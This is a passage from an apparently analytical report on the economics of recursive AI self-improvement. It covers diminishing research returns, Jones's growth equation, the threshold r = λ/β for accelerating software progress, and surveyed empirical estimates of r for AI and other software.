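The same calculation gives much higher values for corn seeds and for the US economy as a whole. Effective research on corn seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yield growth slowed. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure technology by total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while total factor productivity growth slowed.

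| Measure of technology | Rise in technology | Fall in research productivity | β if λ = 1 | r = λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 3 million-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| US total factor productivity since the 1930s | about 3.3-fold | 41-fold | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| US corn yields, 1969–2009 | less than 2-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Bloom and colleagues found that the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. They also compared publicly traded companies' research spending with their growth in sales, employment and market value, and found that research productivity fell by around 10% a year on average. The company figures are weaker evidence, because a firm can grow by entering a larger market without improving its technology.

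Clancy reports that later work found the same pattern among companies in China and Germany, and in most of a wider set of countries and industries. He sees few exceptions to the finding that steady percentage growth takes ever more research.

### Whether percentage growth is the right yardstick

Some critics accept these measurements but deny that they show ideas becoming harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s. It argues that the next doubling would add as many transistors as all the previous doublings combined, so it is not surprising that it takes 25 times as many researchers as the first (the figure in an early draft).

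Clancy illustrates the disagreement with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 to 150. Measured in bushels added per year, research productivity did not decline. Bloom and colleagues would say it did, because they use the growth rate, which fell from 1.5% to 1% a year.

In Jones's equation, a constant absolute gain from constant effort means that β is exactly 1. That is far below the 7.2 in the table, although both numbers describe American corn. The difference arises mainly because the lower estimate is based on all agricultural research, which hardly grew, while the higher one is based on research on corn seeds, which grew enormously. An estimate of β therefore depends heavily on which researchers the economist counts.

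The medical evidence is measured in years of life, an absolute unit rather than a percentage, and the number of years gained per trial still fell.

Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel raised a different objection, which Clancy also reviews. They argued that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology, so measuring improvement within one kind misses most of it. For example, breeding faster horses may get harder, but inventing the car still makes travel faster. Bloom and colleagues can reply that their medical data span several such inventions, from antibiotics to gene therapy, and research productivity still fell.

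### Product lines and falling talent

An older theory explains the economy-wide figures without assuming that discoveries get harder to make. In 1998 the economist Alwyn Young proposed that a growing economy spreads its research over more products. Suppose 100 researchers work on ten products, and a larger economy later has 200 researchers working on 20. Each product still has ten researchers and improves as fast as before. Economy-wide research has doubled without raising growth, even though no individual problem has become harder.

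Bloom and colleagues studied single technologies largely to test whether research productivity falls because researchers spread across more products. In semiconductors, the 18-fold increase in research effort went into the same line of improvement, so spreading cannot explain the decline in productivity there. It may still explain part of the economy-wide decline, but that part would matter less for AI research, because a developer that wants more efficient algorithms can assign its additional AI researchers to that problem rather than to new products.

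Critics have also asked whether spending on researchers is a good measure of effort. One objection, discussed on the blog Nintil, is that universities have filled up with poorly paid researchers who contribute little. This might distort the economy-wide count, but not the count for Moore's law, which covers only the semiconductor industry. Nintil also adjusted the spending for consumer prices instead of wages and got the same result.

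A more serious problem is that average talent falls as research expands, which makes discoveries seem harder to make than they are and also distorts estimates of λ. Ekerdt and Wu expect the effect to be temporary, since average talent stops falling once research stops drawing in a larger share of workers. Bloom and colleagues argue that their measure partly accounts for the problem, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to total spending.

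By a rough calculation, if the average American researcher today were only half as able as in the 1930s, research productivity adjusted for ability would have fallen about 20-fold instead of 41-fold, and β would be about 2.5. To bring β down to 1, the average researcher would need to be about a twelfth as able as in the 1930s, which is hard to believe. Selection can shrink the economy-wide estimate considerably, but it probably cannot account for all of it.

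### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

A more fundamental challenge is that Bloom and colleagues observe research spending and economic growth, but not the ideas in between. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separately examines the step from research to ideas and the step from ideas to growth. It uses patents as its measure of ideas, and matches US patents to census records covering all private employers from 1977 to 2021.

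Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, as did measures that give more weight to highly cited or breakthrough patents. The older finding that patents per dollar were falling reappears if the sample includes only publicly traded companies, which account for a shrinking share of patents. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending was followed by a rise in its patents of about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% at the end. These correlations don't prove that the spending caused the patents, but other factors that affect both could explain the rise from 2.6% to 4.8% only if their influence grew over time.

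Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the later years. But the growth left over after accounting for patents declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, and also mention regulation and market structure among the things that affect growth. An article in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

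These results are partly compatible with those of Bloom and colleagues, because Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate of technology by research effort, while Fort and colleagues divide the number of new ideas by it. With λ = 1, new ideas per unit of effort in Jones's equation equal δ · A^(1−β), which rises with A whenever β is below 1. If each patent adds a similar amount to technology, rising patents per dollar rule out a β of 3.1 but are consistent with a β of 0.5.

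However, patents may not all add similar amounts, and many important ideas are never patented. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could be both the main source of growth and increasingly hard to find. The decline in how much firms benefit from each other's ideas could also be a form of fishing-out, if it happens because each new idea makes fewer further advances possible for other firms.

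*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a large enough supply of AI researchers could restore fast economic growth. If Fort and colleagues are right that the obstacle lies between the idea and the market, more researchers would help less. But that obstacle is small inside an AI company. A developer that discovers how to train a model with half the computing power can use the method for its next model without persuading customers or waiting for a regulator. So if Fort and colleagues are right, the economy-wide β overstates the diminishing returns that AI research would face.

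### The dispute over disruptive science

Citation studies can examine ideas without relying on patents or economic growth. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) took the disruption score that Wu, Wang and Evans had used to compare team sizes and applied it to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average score fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 79% to 92%, depending on the field, for patents between 1980 and 2010.

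Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) attributed much of this decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, the paper gets the highest possible score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because no later paper can be counted as citing its predecessors. Such records are more common among older papers. Suppose they make up 20% of the papers in an early year and 2% in a later one, and all other papers average zero. The average score then falls from 0.2 to 0.02, a drop of 90%, although science has not changed. Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that the decline persists when they allow for these records. Other critics blame longer reference lists, which make it more likely that a later paper cites both a work and its predecessors.

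The size of the decline is therefore in doubt. Even an undisputed figure would be hard to convert into a value of β, since a field can become less disruptive because its basic theories are correct. Some of Clancy's other indicators have similar problems. Nearly 90% of the science Nobel Prizes before the 1970s went to discoveries from the preceding 20 years, compared with about half today. This may be because recent discoveries are less important, or because the committees have built up a backlog of older discoveries that deserve prizes.

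Clancy also notes that a real decline could have causes other than the nature of the problems. Companies have withdrawn from basic science, the scientific workforce has aged, and universities reward citations more than they used to. AI researchers would not age, and their developers could reward them for something other than citations. Any part of β that reflects human institutions may therefore disappear when AI systems do the research, but the part that reflects harder problems will remain.

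### What a record of growing effort leaves open

Despite these disputes, steady growth still went together with a rapidly growing research effort, so some kind of resistance is real. But in each case the additional effort came mostly from outside the research itself. Companies hired more chip engineers because they had the money and because universities trained more graduates. Better chips gave those engineers better tools but did not increase their number.

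Automated AI research would differ in this respect, because more efficient software lets the same chips do more research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that global research effort is currently growing by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans.

Suppose that each doubling of technology also doubled the research workforce, and that λ = 1. With the historical estimate of β for chips, the next doubling takes 14% more effort, but twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes 57% as long. If one doubling takes 24 months, the next two take about 14 and 8 months. With the estimate for the US economy, the next doubling takes 8.6 times the effort, so twice as many researchers need 4.3 times as long. After a doubling that takes 24 months, the next takes more than eight years.

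The chip industry and the US economy both advanced fairly steadily for decades while human research effort grew by several per cent a year. If their progress had fed back into research effort, as it could with AI, the chip industry would have accelerated and the economy would have slowed down. We therefore can't tell from steady past growth which would happen to AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* places the dividing line at r = 1, where r measures the returns to research effort, for the case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and needs no experiments. For the US economy, r is well below that line, at 0.32 in the original estimate and 0.25 in Epoch AI's own replication.

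History contains one example of such feedback. Before the twentieth century, better farming fed more people, and some of them had new ideas. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that this explains why, for most of human history, world population grew faster as it became larger. The example shows that feedback can outweigh the growing difficulty of discovery, but the process took thousands of years, and the evidence for it rests on rough estimates of ancient populations.

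### Why the economy-wide value does not carry over to AI software

β varies between fields partly because some problems become difficult sooner than others, and partly because the units differ. Research productivity fell 18-fold for chips and 52-fold for corn, which are not wildly different numbers. But the chips improved 3 million-fold over that time, while corn yields did not even double. An acre receives only so much sunlight, whereas engineers could keep shrinking transistors for decades.

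The choice of unit can change β even within one field. If engineers counted the transistors along one edge of a square chip instead of over its whole surface, the improvement since 1971 would be about 1,700-fold instead of 3 million-fold. Research productivity would still have fallen 18-fold, so β would double to about 0.4.

For an intelligence explosion, progress is best measured by how much additional research an improvement makes possible. If developers halve the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, they can run twice as many on the same chips. Doubling total factor productivity does not directly increase the number of human researchers. The economy-wide β also averages over fields such as medicine and farming, where researchers wait months or years for patients to recover or crops to grow.

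The β for AI software is probably well below the economy-wide value of 3.1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year. With β = 3.1 and λ = 1, research effort would have to grow 30-fold every year to sustain that pace. Even the computing power used to train the largest models, which has grown unusually fast, has grown only about 4.5-fold a year. Whether β for AI software is also below 1 depends on whether research effort has grown more slowly than training efficiency, which has to be measured in AI research itself.

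## When AI supplies the research labour

Jones's equation treats research effort, L, as something that comes from outside: companies hire more people and L goes up. Once AI systems can do all of AI research, L depends on the technology itself, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. If C is the stock of chips, counted by the number of researchers it could run when A equals 1, the workforce is

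L = C · A

and doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With the chips fixed, only the last factor changes. A raises it by enlarging the workforce (λ) and lowers it by making discoveries harder (−β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if β is greater. Since r is λ divided by β, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1, the dividing line in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. If developers also buy more chips, C^λ rises too. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study the case in which economic growth pays for further research.

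Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which this report calls p. This report's r and p both have their threshold at 1, but they are not interchangeable. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.36, for example, r is 1.4 and p is 1.14.

The step from A to L is the weakest part of the derivation because it measures the workforce only by its size. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also make themselves cleverer. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues instead that the step may overstate what a larger workforce can do. If only the total amount of labour mattered, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that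 implausible, and the same doubt applies to a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a single number to measure both how capable AI researchers are and how many copies can run. It counts an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if the improvement speeds up AI progress as much as running twice as many copies would. This requires guessing how many extra copies a given improvement in ability is worth.

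### What r counts

Forethought expresses the threshold in terms of the work needed to double efficiency. Each doubling also doubles the AI workforce, so progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

Forethought's toy model has no crowding, so λ is 1. If each doubling requires 50% more work than the last, r is 1.71. The first three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. If the work triples with each doubling, r is 0.63 and each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

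Solving Jones's equation for the level of technology shows where crowding comes in. Tadepalli gives the solution as

A^β = A₀^β + β · δ · (the sum of L^λ over time)

where A₀ is the starting level. Suppose a field has come so far that its starting level no longer matters. Had its workforce been twice as large throughout, the sum would be 2^λ times as large, and A would be 2^(λ/β), or 2^r, times as high. Twice the workforce therefore buys r doublings of efficiency. Twice the time buys more if λ is below 1, because a team that works for longer doesn't get in its own way. The usual definition of r, in terms of cumulative effort, holds when effort grows at a steady percentage rate, since the workforce and the total work done then double together.

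With r = 1.4, doubling research effort eventually raises efficiency enough to run 2.6 times as many researchers, more than the original doubling. With r = 0.7, it raises efficiency enough to run only 1.6 times as many.

In this model, software keeps improving even when r is below 1, and r determines whether its growth rate rises over time. The threshold at r = 1 therefore differs from the one for the multiplication factor k in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, although the two look similar. The reaction in the pile dies out when k is below 1 and grows exponentially only when k is above 1, whereas software already grows exponentially at r = 1.

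### Growth below, at and above the threshold

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). With λ = 0.5, the growth rate rises by about 10% per doubling if r = 1.4 and falls by about 14% if r = 0.7. With λ = 0.25 and r = 1.4, it rises by about 5%.

These effects are small for a single doubling and build up slowly. After ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, growth is 2.7 times as fast at λ = 0.5 and 1.6 times as fast at λ = 0.25. Davidson and Houlden also give a rough median estimate that, in a software intelligence explosion, software would have to double about five times for the pace of progress to double once.

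The table shows what happens for several values of r if λ is 0.5.

| r | p | Change in growth rate per doubling of A | Path of A in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | −0.06 | −52% | rises as time^0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | −14% | rises as time^4.7 |
| 1 | 1 | none | exponential |
| 1.4 | 1.14 | +10% | infinite at a finite date |
| 3 | 1.33 | +26% | infinite at a finite date |

When r is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero, but A still rises without limit, as a power of time. The power is 1/(β − λ), which can be large. At r = 0.7, once the process is well under way, A grows 25-fold whenever the elapsed time doubles. Ord points out that diminishing returns of this form can never stop A from rising. This follows from the equation used, and a different equation could easily produce a plateau.

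At exactly r = 1, growth is exponential. It would be a remarkable coincidence if λ and β were naturally equal, but Forethought suggests that people might keep progress close to exponential. Governments could restrict AI research when progress seemed too fast and relax the rules when it seemed too slow, much as they imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

When r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as in the eight-month example. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The date when the equation makes A infinite is better read as the latest time by which something missing from the equation must limit growth, such as physical limits or the time it takes to build each new system.

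The comparison between λ and β also assumes that a developer turns every gain in efficiency into additional copies. If it made the existing copies think faster instead, and if research consisted only of thinking, crowding would not increase. The workforce term would then be A instead of A^λ, and progress would accelerate whenever β was below 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, progress would slow if the developer added copies but accelerate if it sped them up. Davidson and Houlden exempt faster thinking from the crowding penalty when they estimate the initial boost from automation, but cautiously apply the penalty to all later gains in labour. A developer could not keep speeding up copies indefinitely, because hardware limits how fast a single copy can run.

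### The jump when automation arrives

If AI systems fully automate research and supply N times the effort that people did, the rate of discovery immediately rises by a factor of N^λ, and the feedback loop starts from that faster pace. With 1,000 times the effort, progress is about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and about 6 times as fast if λ is 0.25. This jump happens whatever the value of r, because β only matters once A starts to rise.

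N is hard to predict. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second, and expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. It estimated that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide were working on AI software, most of them not on the most advanced systems. Those figures suggest a large N. But the first AI system that can do all the research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. In that case there might be hardly any jump, and the loop would start at roughly the pace human researchers had set.

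In Davidson and Houlden's version of full automation, each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI copies that work 30 times as fast, which supplies 900 times the labour. They based their estimate of the resulting speed-up partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who expected such systems to speed up overall AI progress by between 2 and 20 times. For software progress, they settled on a speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. An 8-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies an exponent of about 0.3. This is lower than their λ of 0.6 because the researchers are also limited by a fixed supply of computing power for experiments.

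The word "jump" exaggerates how sudden this would be. Before full automation arrives, AI systems that can do most of the research will already have accelerated it and used up some of the easier improvements.

λ affects both the jump and the acceleration after it, so it has a strong influence on timing. Suppose efficiency doubled every six months before automation, N is 1,000 and r is 1.4. The equation becomes infinite about two months after automation if λ is 0.5, and about 22 months after if λ is 0.25. Halving λ delays the explosion roughly eleven-fold without preventing it. To prevent it, β would have to be at least as large as λ. Evidence that AI researchers would duplicate one another's work is therefore, on its own, evidence for a slower explosion. Whether there is one at all depends on how that duplication compares with the rate at which discoveries get harder.

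### A temporary surge

Tadepalli distinguishes a self-sustaining acceleration from a temporary rise in the growth rate. If r is below 1, the acceleration is not self-sustaining, but the temporary rise can still produce a great deal of progress before it ends.

In Forethought's example, r = 0.7 and efficiency first doubles in one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. In the second year it rises only about four-fold, roughly the pace Forethought estimates for AI software before automation.

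How much progress a surge delivers follows from the same equation. Automation multiplies the growth rate by N^λ, and each 1% rise in A then lowers it by (β − λ)%. The growth rate is back where it started when

A^(β−λ) = N^λ, or A = N^(r/(1−r))

with A measured relative to its level at automation. λ has dropped out of the result. It affects how long the surge lasts, but the total gain depends only on r and N. With a 1,000-fold workforce and r = 0.7, efficiency rises ten million-fold before growth returns to its old rate, if physical limits leave that much room. At the old rate of one doubling every six months, the same gain would have taken 11.6 years.

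| λ (with r = 0.7 and N = 1,000) | Pace just after automation, compared with before | Time until growth is back to its old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1.7 years |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 3.3 years |
| 0.25 | 6 times | 5.5 years |

Even r = 0.32, the low value that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy, gives a 26-fold gain. With λ = 0.5, that amounts to 2.3 years of progress in about eight months. Whether this counts as an intelligence explosion depends on how many years of progress one requires. The gain falls quickly as N gets smaller. With r = 0.7 and only ten times the old research effort, it is about 200-fold instead of ten million-fold.

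A value of r below 1 therefore implies that growth is fastest on the day of full automation and slows down afterwards. This is a weaker claim than the word "fizzle" suggests, because AI research could still go faster than it does now unless N^λ is close to 1.

### How a falling r ends an acceleration

So far r has been constant, but it cannot stay above 1 forever if software efficiency has any limit. At the limit, more research produces no further doublings and r is zero. An acceleration that starts with r above 1 must therefore slow down before software reaches that limit.

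Davidson and Houlden model this by subtracting a fixed amount from r each time software efficiency doubles, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit. Suppose r starts at 2 and loses 0.05 per doubling, with λ fixed at 0.5. It reaches 1 after 20 doublings, when software is about a million times as efficient as at the start. Growth peaks at that point, at roughly nine times its initial rate. It stays above the initial rate until about the 32nd doubling and stops at the 40th. If r started at 1.2 instead, growth would peak after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit.

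Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the straight-line decline is a guess. Returns might worsen much sooner, for instance because the remaining improvements need enormous experiments. They might also hold steady until software is within a factor of ten of its limit. Forethought adds that the earlier full automation comes, the more easy improvements will remain, and the more likely r is to be above 1 at that point.

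Ord is more sceptical about what measurement can show, because whether growth heads for infinity depends on the returns at every level of A, including levels nobody has reached. A measured r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither is conclusive without an assumption about how returns change as A rises. Recent returns are a better guide to the next few doublings.

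### What would put a bound on speed

A constant λ, however small, never puts an upper limit on the growth rate, because a large enough workforce can always push it higher. A bound requires research output that levels off no matter how many workers a developer adds. Write F(L) for the research output of a workforce of size L, and suppose it can never exceed some maximum M. Then

dA/dt = δ · F(L) · A^(1−β)

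growth rate of A ≤ δ · M · A^(−β)

This upper limit does not depend on the workforce or the stock of chips. It is highest at the start and falls as A rises. Once output is close to M, the software improves as if a team of constant size were working on it. The growth rate then falls by β% for each 1% rise in A, and A grows as time^(1/β), without a ceiling.

One simple curve that levels off is

F(L) = M · L / (L + H)

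where H is the workforce that produces half the maximum. On this curve λ is H/(L + H), so it shrinks as the workforce grows. Suppose today's human workforce happens to equal H. Then λ is 0.5 today, and a constant λ of that size would imply a 32-fold speed-up from a 1,000-fold workforce. On the saturating curve the speed-up is just under two-fold, and no workforce could exceed that. If today's λ were 0.75, the most that extra workers could achieve would be a four-fold speed-up.

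In a field with 100 promising ideas, even an unlimited workforce could test only about 1.6 times as many different ideas at once as 100 researchers choosing at random.

Acceleration ends once λ drops below β at the size the workforce has reached, even if a larger workforce would still produce more research. On the saturating curve with β = 0.2, that happens when the workforce reaches four times H. A 1,000-fold workforce would be far past this point on the day of automation, so growth would start to slow immediately.

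The logarithmic model that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to Trammell lies between the two cases. Its growth rate is θ · ln(S). If AI supplies the research effort, S becomes C · A, and growth keeps accelerating because ln(C · A) rises with A. Ord analyses an equation of this form and finds that A grows doubly exponentially, which means it grows faster than any exponential but does not become infinite at a finite date. He also warns that any fishing-out (discoveries getting harder as more are made) would easily destroy this result. In Trammell's model, λ is 1/ln(S), which starts at 0.75. If discoveries also get harder, with β = 0.2, growth starts to slow once research effort has grown about 39-fold, when λ has fallen to 0.2.

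Like crowding, a shortage of something that extra AI researchers cannot supply could make research output level off. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), how far AI can speed up a field depends on the strength of such bottlenecks, the share of tasks AI performs, and how productive it is at them. Tadepalli derives a limit much like the one above for the case in which some research tasks still require people.

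## Measured returns to research effort in AI software

AI systems do not yet do all of AI research, so economists have to infer r from years in which people did the work. While efficiency grows at a steady rate, they can calculate it as they do for the whole economy:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

The growth rates of research effort and efficiency are both continuous, so a quantity that triples every year grows at ln(3), or 1.10 a year. r can also be calculated by dividing the doubling time of effort by the doubling time of efficiency. If effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency every 8, r is 12/8, or 1.5.

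This shortcut avoids estimating λ and β separately, but it is exact only when efficiency grows at a constant rate. The ratio understates r when that growth is speeding up, because rising effort more than offsets the increasing difficulty of discoveries, and overstates r when growth is slowing down.

### An estimate from two growth rates

The most widely used measurement of efficiency comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. For research effort, Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, suggest OpenAI's staff, which has grown at about 0.85 a year since November 2022. At that rate the staff doubles every 9.8 months, so

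r = 9.8 / 8.4 ≈ 1.17

Efficiency rose 2.25-fold with each doubling of staff, slightly more than an automated workforce would need to keep accelerating. But the 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which implies an r between 0.7 and 2.2. That range includes values above and below the threshold for acceleration, and it doesn't account for possible errors in the staff figures.

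### Tests, authors and staff as measures of effort

The cleanest data come from computer chess. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho studied the open-source engine Stockfish for Epoch AI in 2024. Stockfish's developers estimate how many rating points each update adds. Extra computing time also adds rating points at a known rate, so the researchers could convert each update's gain into an equivalent increase in computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is just over one standard error away.

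Stockfish, a chess engine, is the only case in which the researchers could follow both effort and efficiency closely over time, but it may not resemble AI research very much. Forethought points out that the chess algorithms studied do not depend on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Effort was also measured by tests of changes to the software, so the measure may reflect the computing power available for testing as much as the thinking that went into the changes.

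For four other kinds of software, Erdil and his co-authors had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they compared with the number of authors publishing in the field. They used this single data point per field to update a deliberately vague starting estimate. The central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. All four exceed 1, but none by a statistically significant margin, and Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result.

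Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's report for Forethought starts from these figures and adds a rougher one for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which implies an r of about 4. Close to half the classes had hardly improved, so a slightly different selection of algorithms could have lowered the median to almost zero.

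Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upwards. Fine-tuning, prompting and software tools make a trained model more useful, and these gains multiply the gains from better training, so including them might double r. New abilities also matter more than greater efficiency at existing ones, and accounting for this might double r again. Their best guess of 1 to 4 therefore depends largely on their judgement about what the measurements leave out. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central value of 1.2, also derived from computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

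Ho and Whitfill repeated the analysis using the number of published papers to measure effort, because some researchers are more productive than others. Their estimates were 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The 90% interval for language models, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above the threshold.

Tadepalli uses staff at the leading AI companies, which has grown at about 0.86 a year. He also measures a different kind of efficiency. What determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support is the cost of running a finished model, whereas most earlier estimates concern the cost of training one. He gives half the weight to an estimate based on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the cost of reaching a fixed score with openly available models fell 3.2-fold a year, a growth rate of 1.17. The other half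 is split equally among three estimates of training efficiency:

efficiency growth = 1.17/2 + (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09)/6 ≈ 0.92

r = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Tadepalli's 95% interval for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and r exceeded 1 in 56% of his simulations. In his model, an explosion also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough. The interval is probably too narrow, because the simulations draw efficiency growth from a distribution whose 95% range, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes one of the four estimates used to construct it, 0.09. Tadepalli also acknowledges that the data cover different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022, the GPQA figures cover April 2024 to November 2025, and the training estimates go back to 2012.

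Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count both staff and computing power as research effort. They assume each has roughly tripled every year, as training efficiency has, so r is ln(3)/ln(3), or 1. They do not know how AI companies divide their spending between the two, but the division does not affect r if both inputs grow at the same rate.

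| Source | Software | Measure of effort | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | chess engine | tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Epoch AI | computer vision | authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Forethought | AI software in general | several measures, with adjustments | 1–4 | none |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, from computer vision | derived from earlier estimates | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
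| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | language models | staff and computing power | 1 | none |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

These estimates are not fully independent, because several rely on the same measurements of progress in computer vision or language models. Their agreement on values near 1 is therefore weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests.

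When r is close to 1, its exact value matters less than the dispute about it suggests. With λ = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 7% if r is 0.83 and raises it by 2% if r is 1.07. An r of 0.83 rules out a self-sustaining acceleration, but with 1,000 times the research effort, the temporary surge would last until efficiency had risen more than 400 trillion-fold. Software might reach its physical limits before then. Values of r far below 1 would make a much bigger difference.

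### Whose research counts as effort

Ideas cross between fields, so it is hard to measure the research effort behind progress in any one field. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers. Language models rely on them, but the inspiration came largely from computer vision. That work would be left out of a count of language papers, and counting OpenAI's staff would leave out academic research.

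Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. If all of them counted equally, his efficiency figure would give an r of more than 4, which is surely too high, since many of these people do nothing that improves the leading models. Ho and Whitfill also note that ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful because nobody has shown that they work in very large models.

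Leaving out computing power biases the estimate the other way. AI companies have bought chips even faster than they have hired people, and some of the progress credited to researchers came from the extra experiments those chips made possible. To include both inputs, Ho and Whitfill weight each one's growth by its share of research spending. The reasoning is that a company keeps shifting money towards whichever input helps more, so the shares indicate how much each contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing. After some adjustments, they put the share of computing power at about two-thirds and its growth at 1.3 a year:

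growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Efficiency growth is estimated at 1.1. Dividing that by growth in research effort of 1.15 gives an r of 0.96. If effort is measured by staff alone, its growth is 0.85 and r is 1.29, so the choice of effort measure is enough to move r across the threshold of 1.

In a software intelligence explosion, research labour grows while the supply of chips stays fixed. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, and the two inputs multiply together with constant weights, the feedback loop is only a third as strong as measured. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models then falls to 0.63, and all their other estimates also fall below 1. This correction is bigger than any of the others, but it depends on labour and chips combining in this way.

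### How fast algorithms improve

Because researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, they usually estimate how much a model should have improved from the extra computing power used to train it, and credit the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. Errors in the figures for computing power therefore carry over into the estimate of progress, and few companies have published those figures since 2024.

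Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates for language models. Some cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, while others also cover everything developers do afterwards. The table shows the r that each estimate would imply if research effort tripled every year.

| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pretraining of small models | 0.37 |
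| 2.5 times | pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3 times | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | the whole process | 1.14 |
| 10 times | the whole process | 2.1 |

Ho's 2026 estimate of 10 times a year would on its own put r well above the threshold. But a recent speed-up in progress could also produce a figure like this. Ho and Whitfill think progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If it did, the steady path the method depends on has ended.

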